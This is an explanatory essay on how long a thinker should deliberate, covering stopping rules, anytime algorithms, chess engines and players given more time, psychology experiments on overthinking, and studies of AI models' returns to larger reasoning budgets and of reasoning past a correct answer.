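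Calculating the value of every possible course of thought is usually impractical. A common shortcut is to look only one step ahead and stop if the next step isn't worth the time and effort. A thinker who does this can stop too early, because changing one's mind may take several steps.

For example, a thinker might estimate that a safe plan is worth 60 points and a risky one 40. Two independent checks are available, each equally likely to raise or lower the risky plan's estimate by 15 points. One check can raise it only to 55, which isn't enough to change the decision, so a thinker who looks only one step ahead stops immediately. But two good results would raise it to 70, which is 10 points better than the safe plan. This happens a quarter of the time, so the expected gain is 2.5 points. If each check takes time worth one point, and the thinker makes the second only after a good first result,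 the checks take 1.5 points' worth of time on average. Being willing to make both checks therefore gains one point on average.

Hay and colleagues prove that the shortcut of looking only one step ahead can make a thinker stop too early, but never too late. They also prove that the best policy takes, on average, no more steps of computation than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step.

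Stopping early also requires having an answer to act on. Some computer programs produce nothing usable until they finish, but an anytime algorithm finds a rough answer early and improves it as it runs. Its user can interrupt it whenever the time penalty becomes too high. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to control systems made of several such algorithms. The usual guide is a performance profile, an average return curve measured on many similar problems, which gives the quality to expect after each length of running time.

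An average may describe a particular problem badly, and measuring it can require more than a thousand solved examples. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, had a program fit a curve to its progress on the current problem and extrapolate. They compared this method with standard performance profiles on traveling salesman problems with 50 to 90 cities, and tested each with two stopping rules. The rule based on predictions one step ahead lost 14% to 57% of the achievable value, while the rule based on the whole predicted curve lost 1% to 4%.

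| Source of the prediction | Loss, looking one step ahead | Loss, looking at the whole curve |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the current problem | 14–37% | 1.1–1.6% |
| Profile measured in advance | 34–57% | 1.8–3.7% |

Svegliato and colleagues attribute the larger losses to plateaus, stretches of little or no improvement that cause a one-step rule to stop too early. Their one-step rule did nearly as well as the other rule on a robot's route-planning task, where returns diminished smoothly. A thinker whose last hour produced nothing should consider whether that kind of problem usually has plateaus before giving up on it.

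### A bet for a million dollars

A simple model shows how long a thinker should spend on one question. Suppose someone wins a million dollars for answering correctly and loses a million for answering incorrectly. They may think for as long as they like, but they give up a salary of $50,000 a year. After *t* years, their chance of being right is

*P*(*t*) = *P*max − (*P*max − *P*₀)*e*^(−*kt*)

where *P*₀ is the chance at the start, *P*max is the most that thought can achieve, and *k* is the speed of learning. Let *P*₀ be 0.5, *P*max 0.95, and *k* 0.07 a year, so that the thinker makes half of all possible progress in about ten years.

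With a stake of *M* and a salary of *w*, the expected winnings are *M*(2*P* − 1), because the thinker wins *M* with probability *P* and loses it with probability 1 − *P*. The expected profit is *M*(2*P*(*t*) − 1) − *wt*. Setting the marginal return equal to the marginal cost gives

2*Mk*(*P*max − *P*₀)*e*^(−*kt*) = *w*

and solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln[2*Mk*(*P*max − *P*₀) / *w*] / *k*

At first, thinking adds to the expected winnings at a rate of $63,000 a year, somewhat more than the $50,000 salary. The best time to stop is after ln(63,000/50,000)/0.07 years, or about 3.3 years. By then the chance of being right has risen only to 59%. The expected winnings are about $186,000, and the lost salary is $165,000.

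| Stake | Best thinking time | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | none | 50% |
| $1 million | 3.3 years | 59% |
| $10 million | 36 years | 91% |
| $100 million | 69 years | 95% |

If the stake is below about $794,000, thinking isn't worth the salary even at the start. Above that, each tenfold increase in the stake justifies another 33 years of thought. In this model, the right amount of thought grows only with the logarithm of a question's importance.

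### When the prize would otherwise be growing

Now suppose the thinker gives up no salary, but could invest the winnings at a growth rate of *r*, compounded continuously. Each year of thought delays the investment by a year, so the final sum is smaller by a factor of *e*^(−*rt*). If losses grow at the same rate, the quantity to maximize is

*M*(2*P*(*t*) − 1)*e*^(−*rt*)

With *P*₀ at 0.5, the factor 2*P*(*t*) − 1 is proportional to 1 − *e*^(−*kt*), so the best time is the one that maximizes (1 − *e*^(−*kt*))*e*^(−*rt*). Setting the slope to zero gives *ke*^(−*kt*) = *r*(1 − *e*^(−*kt*)), and therefore

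*t* = ln(1 + *k*/*r*) / *k*

At 30% growth the thinker should stop after 3.0 years, and at 100% after just under one year. Learning here is slow compared with growth, so the formula gives roughly 1/*r*, and even a much slower learner should think for about as long. A mind that learned a thousand times faster would stop within weeks.

The stake cancels out of the formula because a larger prize raises the value of being right and the cost of delay in the same proportion. Someone betting a billion dollars should think for exactly as long as someone betting a thousand, and at 100% growth both should bet with only a 53% chance of being right.

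Few people would follow that advice with a billion dollars at stake. It depends on several assumptions. The thinker cares only about the average outcome, so ruin counts for no more than an equal gain. There is no fixed cost, such as a salary, that would make the formula depend on the stake. The stake doesn't affect the speed of learning, although somebody with a billion dollars at risk could hire help. And the decision doesn't affect the growth rate, which is unrealistic for a company whose product might transform the economy.

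The best thinking time of three years at 30% growth also depends on the thinker starting with a 50% chance of being right. An immediate bet then has an expected value of zero, so delaying it loses nothing at first. If the thinker starts with a 60% chance at the same growth rate, it is best to bet immediately.

If growth is going to accelerate, a thinker should stop and act sooner than if it will stay steady. The time to stop is when the percentage gain from another year of thought falls to the growth rate at that moment. With growth steady at 8% a year, this happens after 9.0 years. If growth instead starts at 8% and speeds up so that it would become infinite after 22 years, it happens after about 6.8 years, because the loss from each further year of delay rises while the thinker is still at work.

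### Leaving one problem for another

Most thinkers have other problems waiting. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) used the expected value of computation to control how much effort a program spent on a problem before acting or turning to another one. In ecology, Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976) gives a precise rule for a similar choice, when an animal should leave one patch of food for another. A bird in a berry bush finds fewer berries a minute as it empties the bush, but flying to another takes time. It does best to leave when its rate in the current bush falls to its average rate over the whole trip, including the flights.

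For a thinker, each bush is a problem, and each flight is the time it takes to get started on a new one. Suppose an analyst alternates between two kinds of case, A and B. Each case takes 50 minutes of reading before the analyst can think usefully about it. After that, *t* minutes of thought produce 4√*t* points of value on an A case and 3√*t* on a B case.

| Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Points from both | Total minutes, with reading | Points per minute |
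|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 35 | 150 | 0.233 |
| 64 | 36 | 50 | 200 | 0.250 |
| 100 | 100 | 70 | 300 | 0.233 |

The middle row is the best possible result. The marginal returns are 2/√*t* on A and 1.5/√*t* on B, and the analyst leaves each case when its return has fallen to 0.25 points a minute, which is also the average over the whole 200 minutes. Another minute on either case would still improve it, but by less than the analyst averages per minute. With no other cases and no time penalty, the analyst would have no reason to stop, because 4√*t* keeps growing.

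The best time to leave a case depends heavily on how long it takes to start the next one. If the reading took 12.5 minutes instead of 50, the analyst should leave A cases after 16 minutes and B cases after 9. An analyst who could refuse B cases and always had another A case waiting should refuse them, since spending 50 minutes on each A case would yield 0.28 points a minute.

The theorem assumes that returns diminish steadily, so a plateau can mislead this analyst as easily as a program that looks one step ahead. The analyst must also know the average, but can estimate it from past work without predicting how any particular case will turn out.

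### Deciding how long to decide

Applying any version of the stopping rule takes some thought. If that thought takes much effort, the thinker should decide how much of it to do, which takes more thought, and so on without end. Savage suspected that including the effort of thinking in decision theory would lead to paradox, but couldn't prove it. Horvitz noted in 1987 that programs would need limits on this higher-level reasoning, set by experience or a rule of thumb, to avoid an infinite regress. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) adds that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, though some reasoning about what to compute can still be better than none.

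In many cases the regress quickly becomes less important, because each level has less at stake than the one below. In the million-dollar bet, choosing the best stopping time instead of betting immediately is worth about $21,000. Stopping a year too early or too late loses less than $1,900 of that, which is under two weeks' salary, so it wouldn't be worth spending a month working out the ideal date. The loss is small because the curve of net value is nearly flat around its peak, as it was for the house seller who settled for $170,000.

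That reply is weaker when timing matters a lot, as with the patient whose treatment was losing 0.8% of its value every second. It also depends on the thinker having a roughly correct idea of the return curve. Someone who mistakes a plateau for the peak could lose far more.

A rule of thumb can end the regress at the first level, since a thinker can follow it without first calculating whether it is the best rule. Deadlines and Simon's aspiration levels work this way. A thinker can also learn such rules. Callaway and colleagues trained a program to select computations on three kinds of task, one of which was deciding when to stop, and it came close to the best possible performance on all of them. It was also useful in a simulated emergency, even counting the time it spent choosing what to compute. Learning a rule takes time and effort, but mostly before the decision, and the thinker can reuse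 the rule in many later ones. But a learned rule may fail on unfamiliar problems, where people are likely to be least sure how long to think.

In 1991, the economist Barton Lipman showed formally that, under certain conditions, the endless regress of decisions about decisions has a fixed point, where adding another level changes nothing. This addresses Savage's worry about paradox better than it addresses the practical difficulty, since finding the fixed point could take more computation than a limited thinker can do. In a 1996 review of research on limited rationality, the economist John Conlisk considered the regress a serious obstacle to optimizing deliberation itself. His solution was to stop optimizing at some level and assume that people adapt from experience.

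In resource-rational analysis, which the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed, the researcher rather than the thinker calculates which mental strategy would make the best use of limited time and computing power. The researcher then compares that strategy with what people do. People may have acquired a good strategy through evolution or practice without calculating that it was good. Studying how chess players use their clocks can help show whether they have.

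Fredkin's paradox, named after the physicist Edward Fredkin, is that the more alike two options seem, the harder it is to choose between them, but the less the choice matters. People may therefore spend the most time on their least important decisions. Suppose a family compares two hotels, and each comparison estimates the difference in quality with a typical error of 10 points. If the hotels differ by 10 points, averaging four independent comparisons picks the worse one only 2.3% of the time. If they differ by one point, the family needs 400 comparisons to be as reliable, and choosing correctly gains them only a tenth as much.

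The family can't know at the start that the hotels are so alike, but after twenty comparisons without a clear winner, it has good evidence that they differ little and may as well toss a coin.

A choice can still matter after a long deadlock. Hay and colleagues consider a plan that works half the time and an alternative whose success rate is either one in three or two in three, with both equally likely. Each simulation of the alternative gives a success or a failure, and if there are as many successes as failures after many simulations, the thinker knows no more than at the start. The options still differ by as much as ever, so if simulating was worthwhile at first, it still is. The best policy can therefore, in rare cases, put more computation into a decision than the decision is worth.

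## What happens when people and chess programs get more time?

In chess, researchers can measure how much each increase in thinking time improves play. The position doesn't change while a player thinks, the clock records how long the player took, and a strong program can grade the move afterwards. A program can also play against a copy of itself that differs only in having more time.

### One more move ahead

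Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score per game of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and 200 points gives 76%.

In 1982 the computer scientist Ken Thompson had versions of Belle, then the world champion chess machine, play one another. Each version searched one ply (a single move by one player) deeper than the last. At depths of 3 to 8, each extra ply added 246 rating points on average, and the gain showed no sign of shrinking. In a second experiment in 1983, which went to 9 plies, the average gain was 217 points. Even a constant gain per ply means roughly logarithmic returns to time, but most people had expected the gain per ply to fall.

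Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, pointed out that Thompson's matches had only 20 games each. A 15–5 result is statistically compatible with a true advantage of between about 40 and 480 rating points, so a decline could easily have gone unnoticed. Heinz therefore had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 14,650 games against itself, with one side always searching a ply deeper.

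| Depths in plies | Gain in Elo points | Deeper side won | Drew | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 159 | 56% | 31% | 13% |
| 7 against 6 | 169 | 55% | 36% | 10% |
| 8 against 7 | 137 | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| 9 against 8 | 118 | 44% | 45% | 11% |
| 10 against 9 | 112 | 41% | 48% | 10% |
| 11 against 10 | 101 | 38% | 51% | 10% |
| 12 against 11 | 84 | 36% | 52% | 12% |

The gain halved between the second row and the last. Heinz concluded with 95% confidence that plies beyond a depth of 8 were worth less than earlier ones. Haworth (2003) recalculated the statistics and found somewhat stronger evidence for this.

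Later engines show the same decline when testers double the time instead of adding a ply. Rebel's *time odds matches* (2021) reports tests that Ed Schröder, the programmer of the engine Rebel, ran on eleven engines. The table shows how many points five of them gained from each doubling of their average time per move.

| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
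| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Dragon 2.5 | 3650 | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 |
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |

Individual figures are noisy, but the strongest engines gain the least from extra time. Fruit, which is about a thousand points weaker than Stockfish 14, gained almost as much from the fourth doubling as from the first.

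Another way to look for diminishing returns is to count how often a program switches to a new best move as it searches deeper. The evidence conflicts. Heinz cites a test in which the program Crafty switched 15% to 17% of the time at depths of 9 to 14 plies, with hardly any decline. Schröder (2002), in *The law of diminishing returns*, reported that Rebel switched less than 2% of the time from 16 plies on. Guid and Bratko (2007) studied more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the pattern depends partly on how well the program evaluates positions. The frequency of switching is also a poor measure of improvement, because the new move may be no better than the old one.

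### How draws set a ceiling

Most players and programmers believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. If so, no amount of thought can beat an opponent who plays well enough, and two very strong players will draw nearly every game however much longer one of them thinks. With 16 seconds a move, Stockfish 14 drew 89% of its games against a copy that had 8. Schröder's *Pre-release study about draw rates and diminishing returns* reports a small test by another tester in which Stockfish had twelve times as long as its copy and drew all 12 games.

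Correspondence chess shows what happens when players have days for each move. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses. Today's players are allowed to use engines. A post on the US Chess forum, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, reports that only the last-placed player in the 2022 final won or lost more than two games.

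Frequent draws also make the Elo scale a misleading guide to how much better the moves are. *Useful data*, a page of test results from the Stockfish project, shows how large this distortion is. Stockfish 14 played the newer Stockfish 17, first with equal time and then with four and eight times as much. Some games began from balanced openings and others from openings that favor one side, which produce fewer draws. The page also gives a draw-adjusted score, which pairs the two games played from each opening with colors reversed and ignores pairs that end level.

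| Scale | Average gain per doubling, from equal time to 4 times | Gain from 4 to 8 times |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, balanced openings | 26 | 12 |
| Elo, unbalanced openings | 38 | 42 |
| Draw-adjusted, balanced openings | 52 | 53 |
| Draw-adjusted, unbalanced openings | 61 | 48 |

In ordinary Elo with balanced openings, the last doubling of thinking time was worth less than half as much as the earlier ones. On the draw-adjusted scale, the same games show almost perfectly logarithmic returns, with each doubling adding nearly the same amount. So part of the decline in chess comes from the rules, which turn a small advantage into a draw.

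In Heinz's games, the version searching 7 plies won 5.6 games for each one it lost to the 6-ply version. At 12 plies against 11, the deeper version won only 3.0 for each loss, so draws don't account for all of the decline in the benefit of an extra ply.

### Training against searching in Hex

The exact ceiling on playing strength is unknown in chess but known in small versions of Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain of pieces. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing itself and combines a network's evaluations with search. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, sizes at which an existing program plays perfectly.

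Strength rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training computation until play was perfect. Before that point, a program with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the time. Jones noticed that a simple contest gives the same odds. Each player gets a number of random draws in proportion to its computation, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time. This is the model of a thinker who keeps the best of many ideas, although Jones thinks the matching odds may be a coincidence. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) later found orderly scaling with computation in Connect Four and Pentago too.

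Jones also varied how much the trained programs searched during a game. More search made each program stronger, along an S-curve that flattened at the top. On the 9×9 board, a program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, until there was no search left to remove. Training happens only once but takes a lot of computation, because it has to prepare the program for every position it might meet, whereas a search deals with only one.

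### Grandmasters in fast and slow games

Strong human players also see a lot at a glance. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon, in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), studied games in which Garry Kasparov faced about half a dozen strong opponents at once. He had far less time for each move than in a tournament, but he played only about 100 Elo points worse.

A hundred points is still a substantial loss, and slower play does reduce mistakes. In *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search* (2003), Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared hundreds of games by the same 23 grandmasters, including classical games lasting several hours and rapid games in which each player had roughly half an hour. They used a chess program to count blunders, which were moves that lost the equivalent of at least a pawn and a half. The grandmasters made about 5 blunders per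 1,000 moves in classical games and about 7 in rapid ones. Playing rapid games blindfold did not significantly increase their blunder rate.

Chabris and Hearst concluded that looking ahead matters more to expertise than some theories imply. Gobet (2003), in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, replied that the results fit the theory that experts rely mainly on recognizing patterns. The blunder rates are consistent with both views. At 40 moves a game, a grandmaster would blunder about once every five classical games and slightly more than once every four rapid games. That difference could easily decide a tournament, but it is a modest benefit from several times as much thought.

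In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) gave experts and weaker tournament players positions that each had a clear best move. The players thought aloud for a few minutes, and a program compared the first move they mentioned with the one they finally chose. The final move was better on average for both groups, in both easy and hard positions. The positions were tactical, where calculation is useful, so the benefit may be smaller in other kinds of positions.

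Online games provide much larger samples. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2023) used millions of moves from the website Lichess. The table shows four kinds of game in which the players had similar average ratings.

| Time for the whole game, per player | Average time per move | Average rating | Average loss per move, in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 1601 | 1.75 |
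| 1 minute | 1.6 seconds | 1592 | 1.13 |
| 5 minutes | 6.1 seconds | 1563 | 0.96 |
| 10 minutes | 10.3 seconds | 1571 | 1.01 |

From this, extra time seems to add little after the first few seconds, but different people chose to play at different speeds, and Lichess rates fast and slow play separately. Howard addressed the first problem by comparing moves by people who played at several speeds, and found that more time improved their moves.

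### Why long thinks often end in bad moves

In a simple comparison of quick and slow moves, the slow ones tend to be worse. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, analyzed 80,359 moves from 1,592 tournament games between players rated at least 2500. They left out each player's first fifteen moves, which professionals often know by heart, and checked whether each later move was the one Stockfish rated best. Each additional minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point lower chance of playing Stockfish's top choice.

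Players spend more time on harder positions, and this alone could produce the pattern. Suppose a player finds the best move in clear positions 80% of the time after thirty seconds and 85% after five minutes. In unclear positions, the figures are 30% and 50%. If the player spends thirty seconds on each clear position and five minutes on each unclear one, the quick moves will be right 80% of the time and the slow ones 50%, even though more thought helps in both kinds of position.

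Sunde and colleagues tried to remove this effect by adjusting for difficulty, which they measured by how many positions Stockfish had to search and how much better the best move was than the second best. They also adjusted for the time left on the clock. With these adjustments, the penalty for an extra minute fell from 2.3 percentage points to 1.6. The published version, *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (2026), reports the same pattern. According to Silicon Canals, it covers more than 215,000 moves, including many from rapid and blitz games.

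These adjustments can't capture how hard a position is for a particular player on a particular day. A position that is simple for Stockfish may baffle someone who has never seen one like it. Players also decide when to stop thinking, so those who see a good move early play it, while the long thinks come mostly from those who haven't found one. Sunde and colleagues discuss both kinds of selection, and they find that players with more time left on the clock chose slightly better moves when time spent on the move was held equal. The headline of Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* therefore goes beyond the evidence. The study links longer thinks to worse moves, but it doesn't show that stopping sooner would have produced better ones.

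### Do players stop at the right time?

The stopping rule implies that players should spend their time where it is likely to improve the move most. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested this on 12.5 million Lichess games. For each position, they compared the move Stockfish picks after searching one ply ahead with the move it picks after searching about fifteen. They defined the benefit of computation as the difference between the two moves' chances of winning, so it was zero when both searches picked the same move.

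Players thought longer where the benefit was larger. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when computation could raise the chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it could add nothing. The link was stronger among better players, but even for them it was weak, with typical correlations between 0.1 and 0.2. Players also slowed down in positions where more computation could plausibly have changed the best move but didn't. That makes sense, because a player has to decide whether to think longer before knowing whether it will change the move.

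Players who spend more time on the right moves may still spend too much or too little on them. Howard measured this by comparing how much another second improves the current move with how much that second would be worth later in the game. For the best players, Howard could find no significant difference between the two. Weaker players thought for too long when time was short, so their last seconds on a move helped less than they would have later. When Lichess warns players that they are running low on time, with a beep and a change in the clock's color, they speed up and make somewhat larger mistakes, but Howard estimates that this brings them closer to the best use of their time.

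### More information and more confidence

The best answer is harder to identify outside games, and many famous experiments on "thinking more" didn't vary thinking time. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp varied how much information people had. He gave 32 people, eight of them clinical psychologists, a real man's life story in four installments. After each installment, they answered the same 25 questions about the man's behavior and attitudes, each with five options.

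| Installments read | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 33% |
| 2 | 23% | 39% |
| 3 | 28% | 46% |
| 4 | 28% | 53% |

Guessing would have given 20% accuracy. The readers' confidence rose by 20 percentage points, while their accuracy rose by about two, a gain that was not statistically significant. They may have been unable to use what they read, or the life story may have had little bearing on the questions. In the second case, the result reflects a limit on how accurate they could have been more than poor thinking.

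Later studies also found a gap between confidence and accuracy. When Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie (2008) gave people increasing amounts of information for predicting college football games, confidence rose more than accuracy. They attribute this to people's limited ability to combine many facts. Crystal Hall, Lynn Ariss and Alexander Todorov (2007) found that people predicting basketball games became more confident and less accurate when they were told the team names as well as the statistics. Someone who studies a case until they feel sure may therefore stop at the wrong point, because their confidence can grow while their answer stays the same.

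### Analyzing one's reasons

In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler varied what people thought about. About fifty students tasted and rated five strawberry jams, half of them after writing down why they liked or disliked each one. The ratings of students who just tasted had an average correlation of 0.55 with those of trained tasters, compared with 0.11 for students who gave reasons. In a second experiment, students who analyzed their reasons for choosing courses were less likely to pick those that earlier students had rated highly.

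Wilson and Schooler argue that people write down reasons that are easy to put into words, then adjust their opinion to match. A student may find it easier to describe a jam's lumps than its flavor. Thinking this way can make an answer worse, but only if the important considerations are hard to express. The jam experiment was small, and a student who disagrees with professional tasters about what is delicious hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

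John McMackin and Paul Slovic (2000) tested the same idea with two tasks. Giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like some advertisements, as Wilson and Schooler would expect. But it made them better at estimating unknown quantities, a task that people can break into steps. *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) reports that intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew a lot about basketball or designer handbags.

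### Leaving a problem alone

People often say that an answer came to them after they had put a problem aside. Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod (2009) combined 117 studies of these breaks, which psychologists call incubation, and found a fairly small average benefit of about 0.3 standard deviations. The benefit was larger for tasks that require many different ideas than for puzzles with a single solution, and larger when people had worked longer on the problem before the break. Demanding work during the break reduced the benefit.

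Most of these breaks lasted minutes, so the studies don't show what a month away from a problem would do. They do suggest that people may get further in two half-hours with a break between them than in one unbroken hour, perhaps because they drop a wrong approach that they would otherwise have kept trying.

There is reasonable evidence that a break can help a stuck thinker, but little that it can replace deliberate thought. In 2006 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported that people made better complex choices, such as which car to buy, when they were distracted for a few minutes than when they deliberated. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) repeated the comparison with 399 participants and found no advantage for distraction. They also reviewed earlier experiments and attributed the positive results mainly to small samples.

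### From minutes to years

Almost all these experiments end within a few hours. Schröder's tests cover four doublings of time and Howard's games about six. Going from five minutes to a century takes more than 23. A curve that rises steadily over six doublings might reach its ceiling at the seventh or keep rising for another seventeen, and we can't tell which from these measurements. In chess, at least, the draws suggest that the strongest programs are already close to the ceiling.

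Participants in these experiments also couldn't do most of what people would do with a year. Nobody in Oskamp's study could interview the man, and none of Moxley's players could study similar positions before choosing a move. Over longer periods, people learn new methods, check their ideas against results and discover that they have been asking the wrong question. Some of this requires new information, and some of it only more thought. Either could raise the whole return curve, so a lack of improvement between the fourth and fifth minutes is weak evidence about what would happen between the fourth and fifth years. But people given years may also become attached to a bad idea, which an experiment lasting an afternoon would also miss.

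Kasparov's simultaneous games show how much years of study can matter. His opponents had more time for each move than he did, but he usually won because he had spent decades learning what to look for.

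## What happens when AI models are given more time to think?

Researchers can control an AI model's thinking much more closely than a person's. They can count every token, interrupt the model at any point, and rerun it from there as often as they like, because nothing carries over from one rerun to the next. They can also let it think hundreds of times longer, while most of the chess experiments covered only a few doublings.

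### Raising the token budget

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran six models on five sets of hard tasks. The models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Each model made ten separate attempts at every task, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When an attempt became too long for the model's context window, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, but a program ended the attempt if the model kept giving essentially the same one. In half the attempts, the model was told after each answer whether that answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one. In the other half, it saw only the message "Your answer has been saved".

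The table compares scores at the raised budget with scores at the top of the range that evaluators normally use. The last column shows the average gain per doubling of the budget.

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised budget | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
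| TerminalBench (jobs on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench's total gain is small mainly because its token budget rose so little. Its scores rose almost as fast per doubling of the budget as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving when they reached the token limit. The FrontierMath figure is the least reliable because it comes from only 12 problems. On both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the margin of error is nearly as large as the gain.

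On HealthBench, by contrast, giving models 600 times the usual reasoning budget barely improved their scores. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may lack the medical knowledge they need, that the AI grader may not detect further improvement, or that the setup may not suit the task. If the problem is missing knowledge, more reasoning could not have improved the models' results after the first few thousand tokens.

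A flat curve can also have opposite causes in different models. One of the Institute's hacking tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. The oldest and newest models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both stopped improving partway through the budget. Sonnet seems to have got stuck early in the attack, while Mythos had already completed most of it.

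Newer models generally made better use of large token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while most later ones kept improving for longer. The newer models gained mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. They also used fewer tokens on tasks that older models could already do, but less consistently.

### Being told that an answer is wrong

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Models got about 24% of the questions right on their first try. When they learned after each try whether they were right, more tries raised their score by 25 percentage points, to about half. Without feedback, more tries added only 9 points.

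Part of the difference is that the feedback "wrong" gives the model new information by ruling out an answer it might otherwise have kept. Feedback also keeps the model working. Without it, 98% of attempts on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and 2% because it ran out of tokens. A larger token budget doesn't help a model that stops before using up the one it has.

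On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, feedback did not significantly change how often models eventually succeeded. The models could run code on both benchmarks, which gave them some way to check their own work.

In this study, an attempt counted as a success from the moment the model first submitted a right answer, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one. On HealthBench, where answers earn partial credit, the best answer counted. The return curves therefore can't fall, even if the model's later answers get worse. This scoring is reasonable when the model gets feedback, because the model can use it to stop at the right time, but it is generous when there is no feedback, because a user wouldn't know which answer to keep.

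McFadyen and colleagues therefore rescored the attempts without feedback, counting only the first answer or only the last. Success rates dropped on most of the tests, especially HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then went on to a worse one. Rates didn't drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models stayed with right answers once they reached them. In a small trial, having an AI model choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some tests.

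### Reasoning past the best answer

Researchers can find the point at which a chain of reasoning is most likely to lead to a right answer by cutting it short at many points and asking for an answer at each one. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with six open models from OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, none of them among the strongest of the time. Each model wrote 16 chains of reasoning for every question. The researchers cut each chain roughly every 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. The share of right answers at each cut shows how accuracy changes over a single chain of reasoning.

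| Test | Share of reasoning after the best point | Accuracy lost by the end, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 57% | 4.9 |
| MATH500 (mostly easier mathematics) | 79% | 1.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 61% | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 60% | 12.4 |
| Average | 64% | 9.0 |

Wasted reasoning isn't always harmful. On MATH500, the models did nearly four-fifths of their reasoning after the best stopping point but lost little accuracy. On GPQA, they wasted less of their reasoning but lost far more accuracy.

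The optimizer's curse probably exaggerates these losses too, because Guan and colleagues picked each chain's best cut in hindsight from noisy scores. Suppose a model had a 50% chance of answering correctly at every one of 32 cuts. The best-looking cut would score about 75% on average by luck, so the model would seem to lose 25 points by continuing to think, even though it lost nothing. Luck matters much less on questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, so the bias in the real figures must be smaller than this. Still, nine points is better read as an upper estimate of the harm.

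Comparing accuracy at each cutoff in a chain of reasoning with accuracy at the next avoids having to pick a best point. Early in a chain, another step raised accuracy more often than it lowered it. Later, most steps changed nothing, and those that did sometimes lowered accuracy more often than they raised it.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, counted how often a model's chain of thought reaches the right answer but ends on a wrong one. They mostly tested models that reason about images, but also tested Qwen3 and InternS1 on text alone.

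| Model and test | Right without reasoning | Right after full reasoning | Right at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37% | 56% | 78% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37% | 64% | 85% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25% | 58% | 92% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11% | 39% | 72% |

Both models did far better with full reasoning than with none. But they lost a right answer on 20% to 22% of the science questions and on a third of the mathematics problems.

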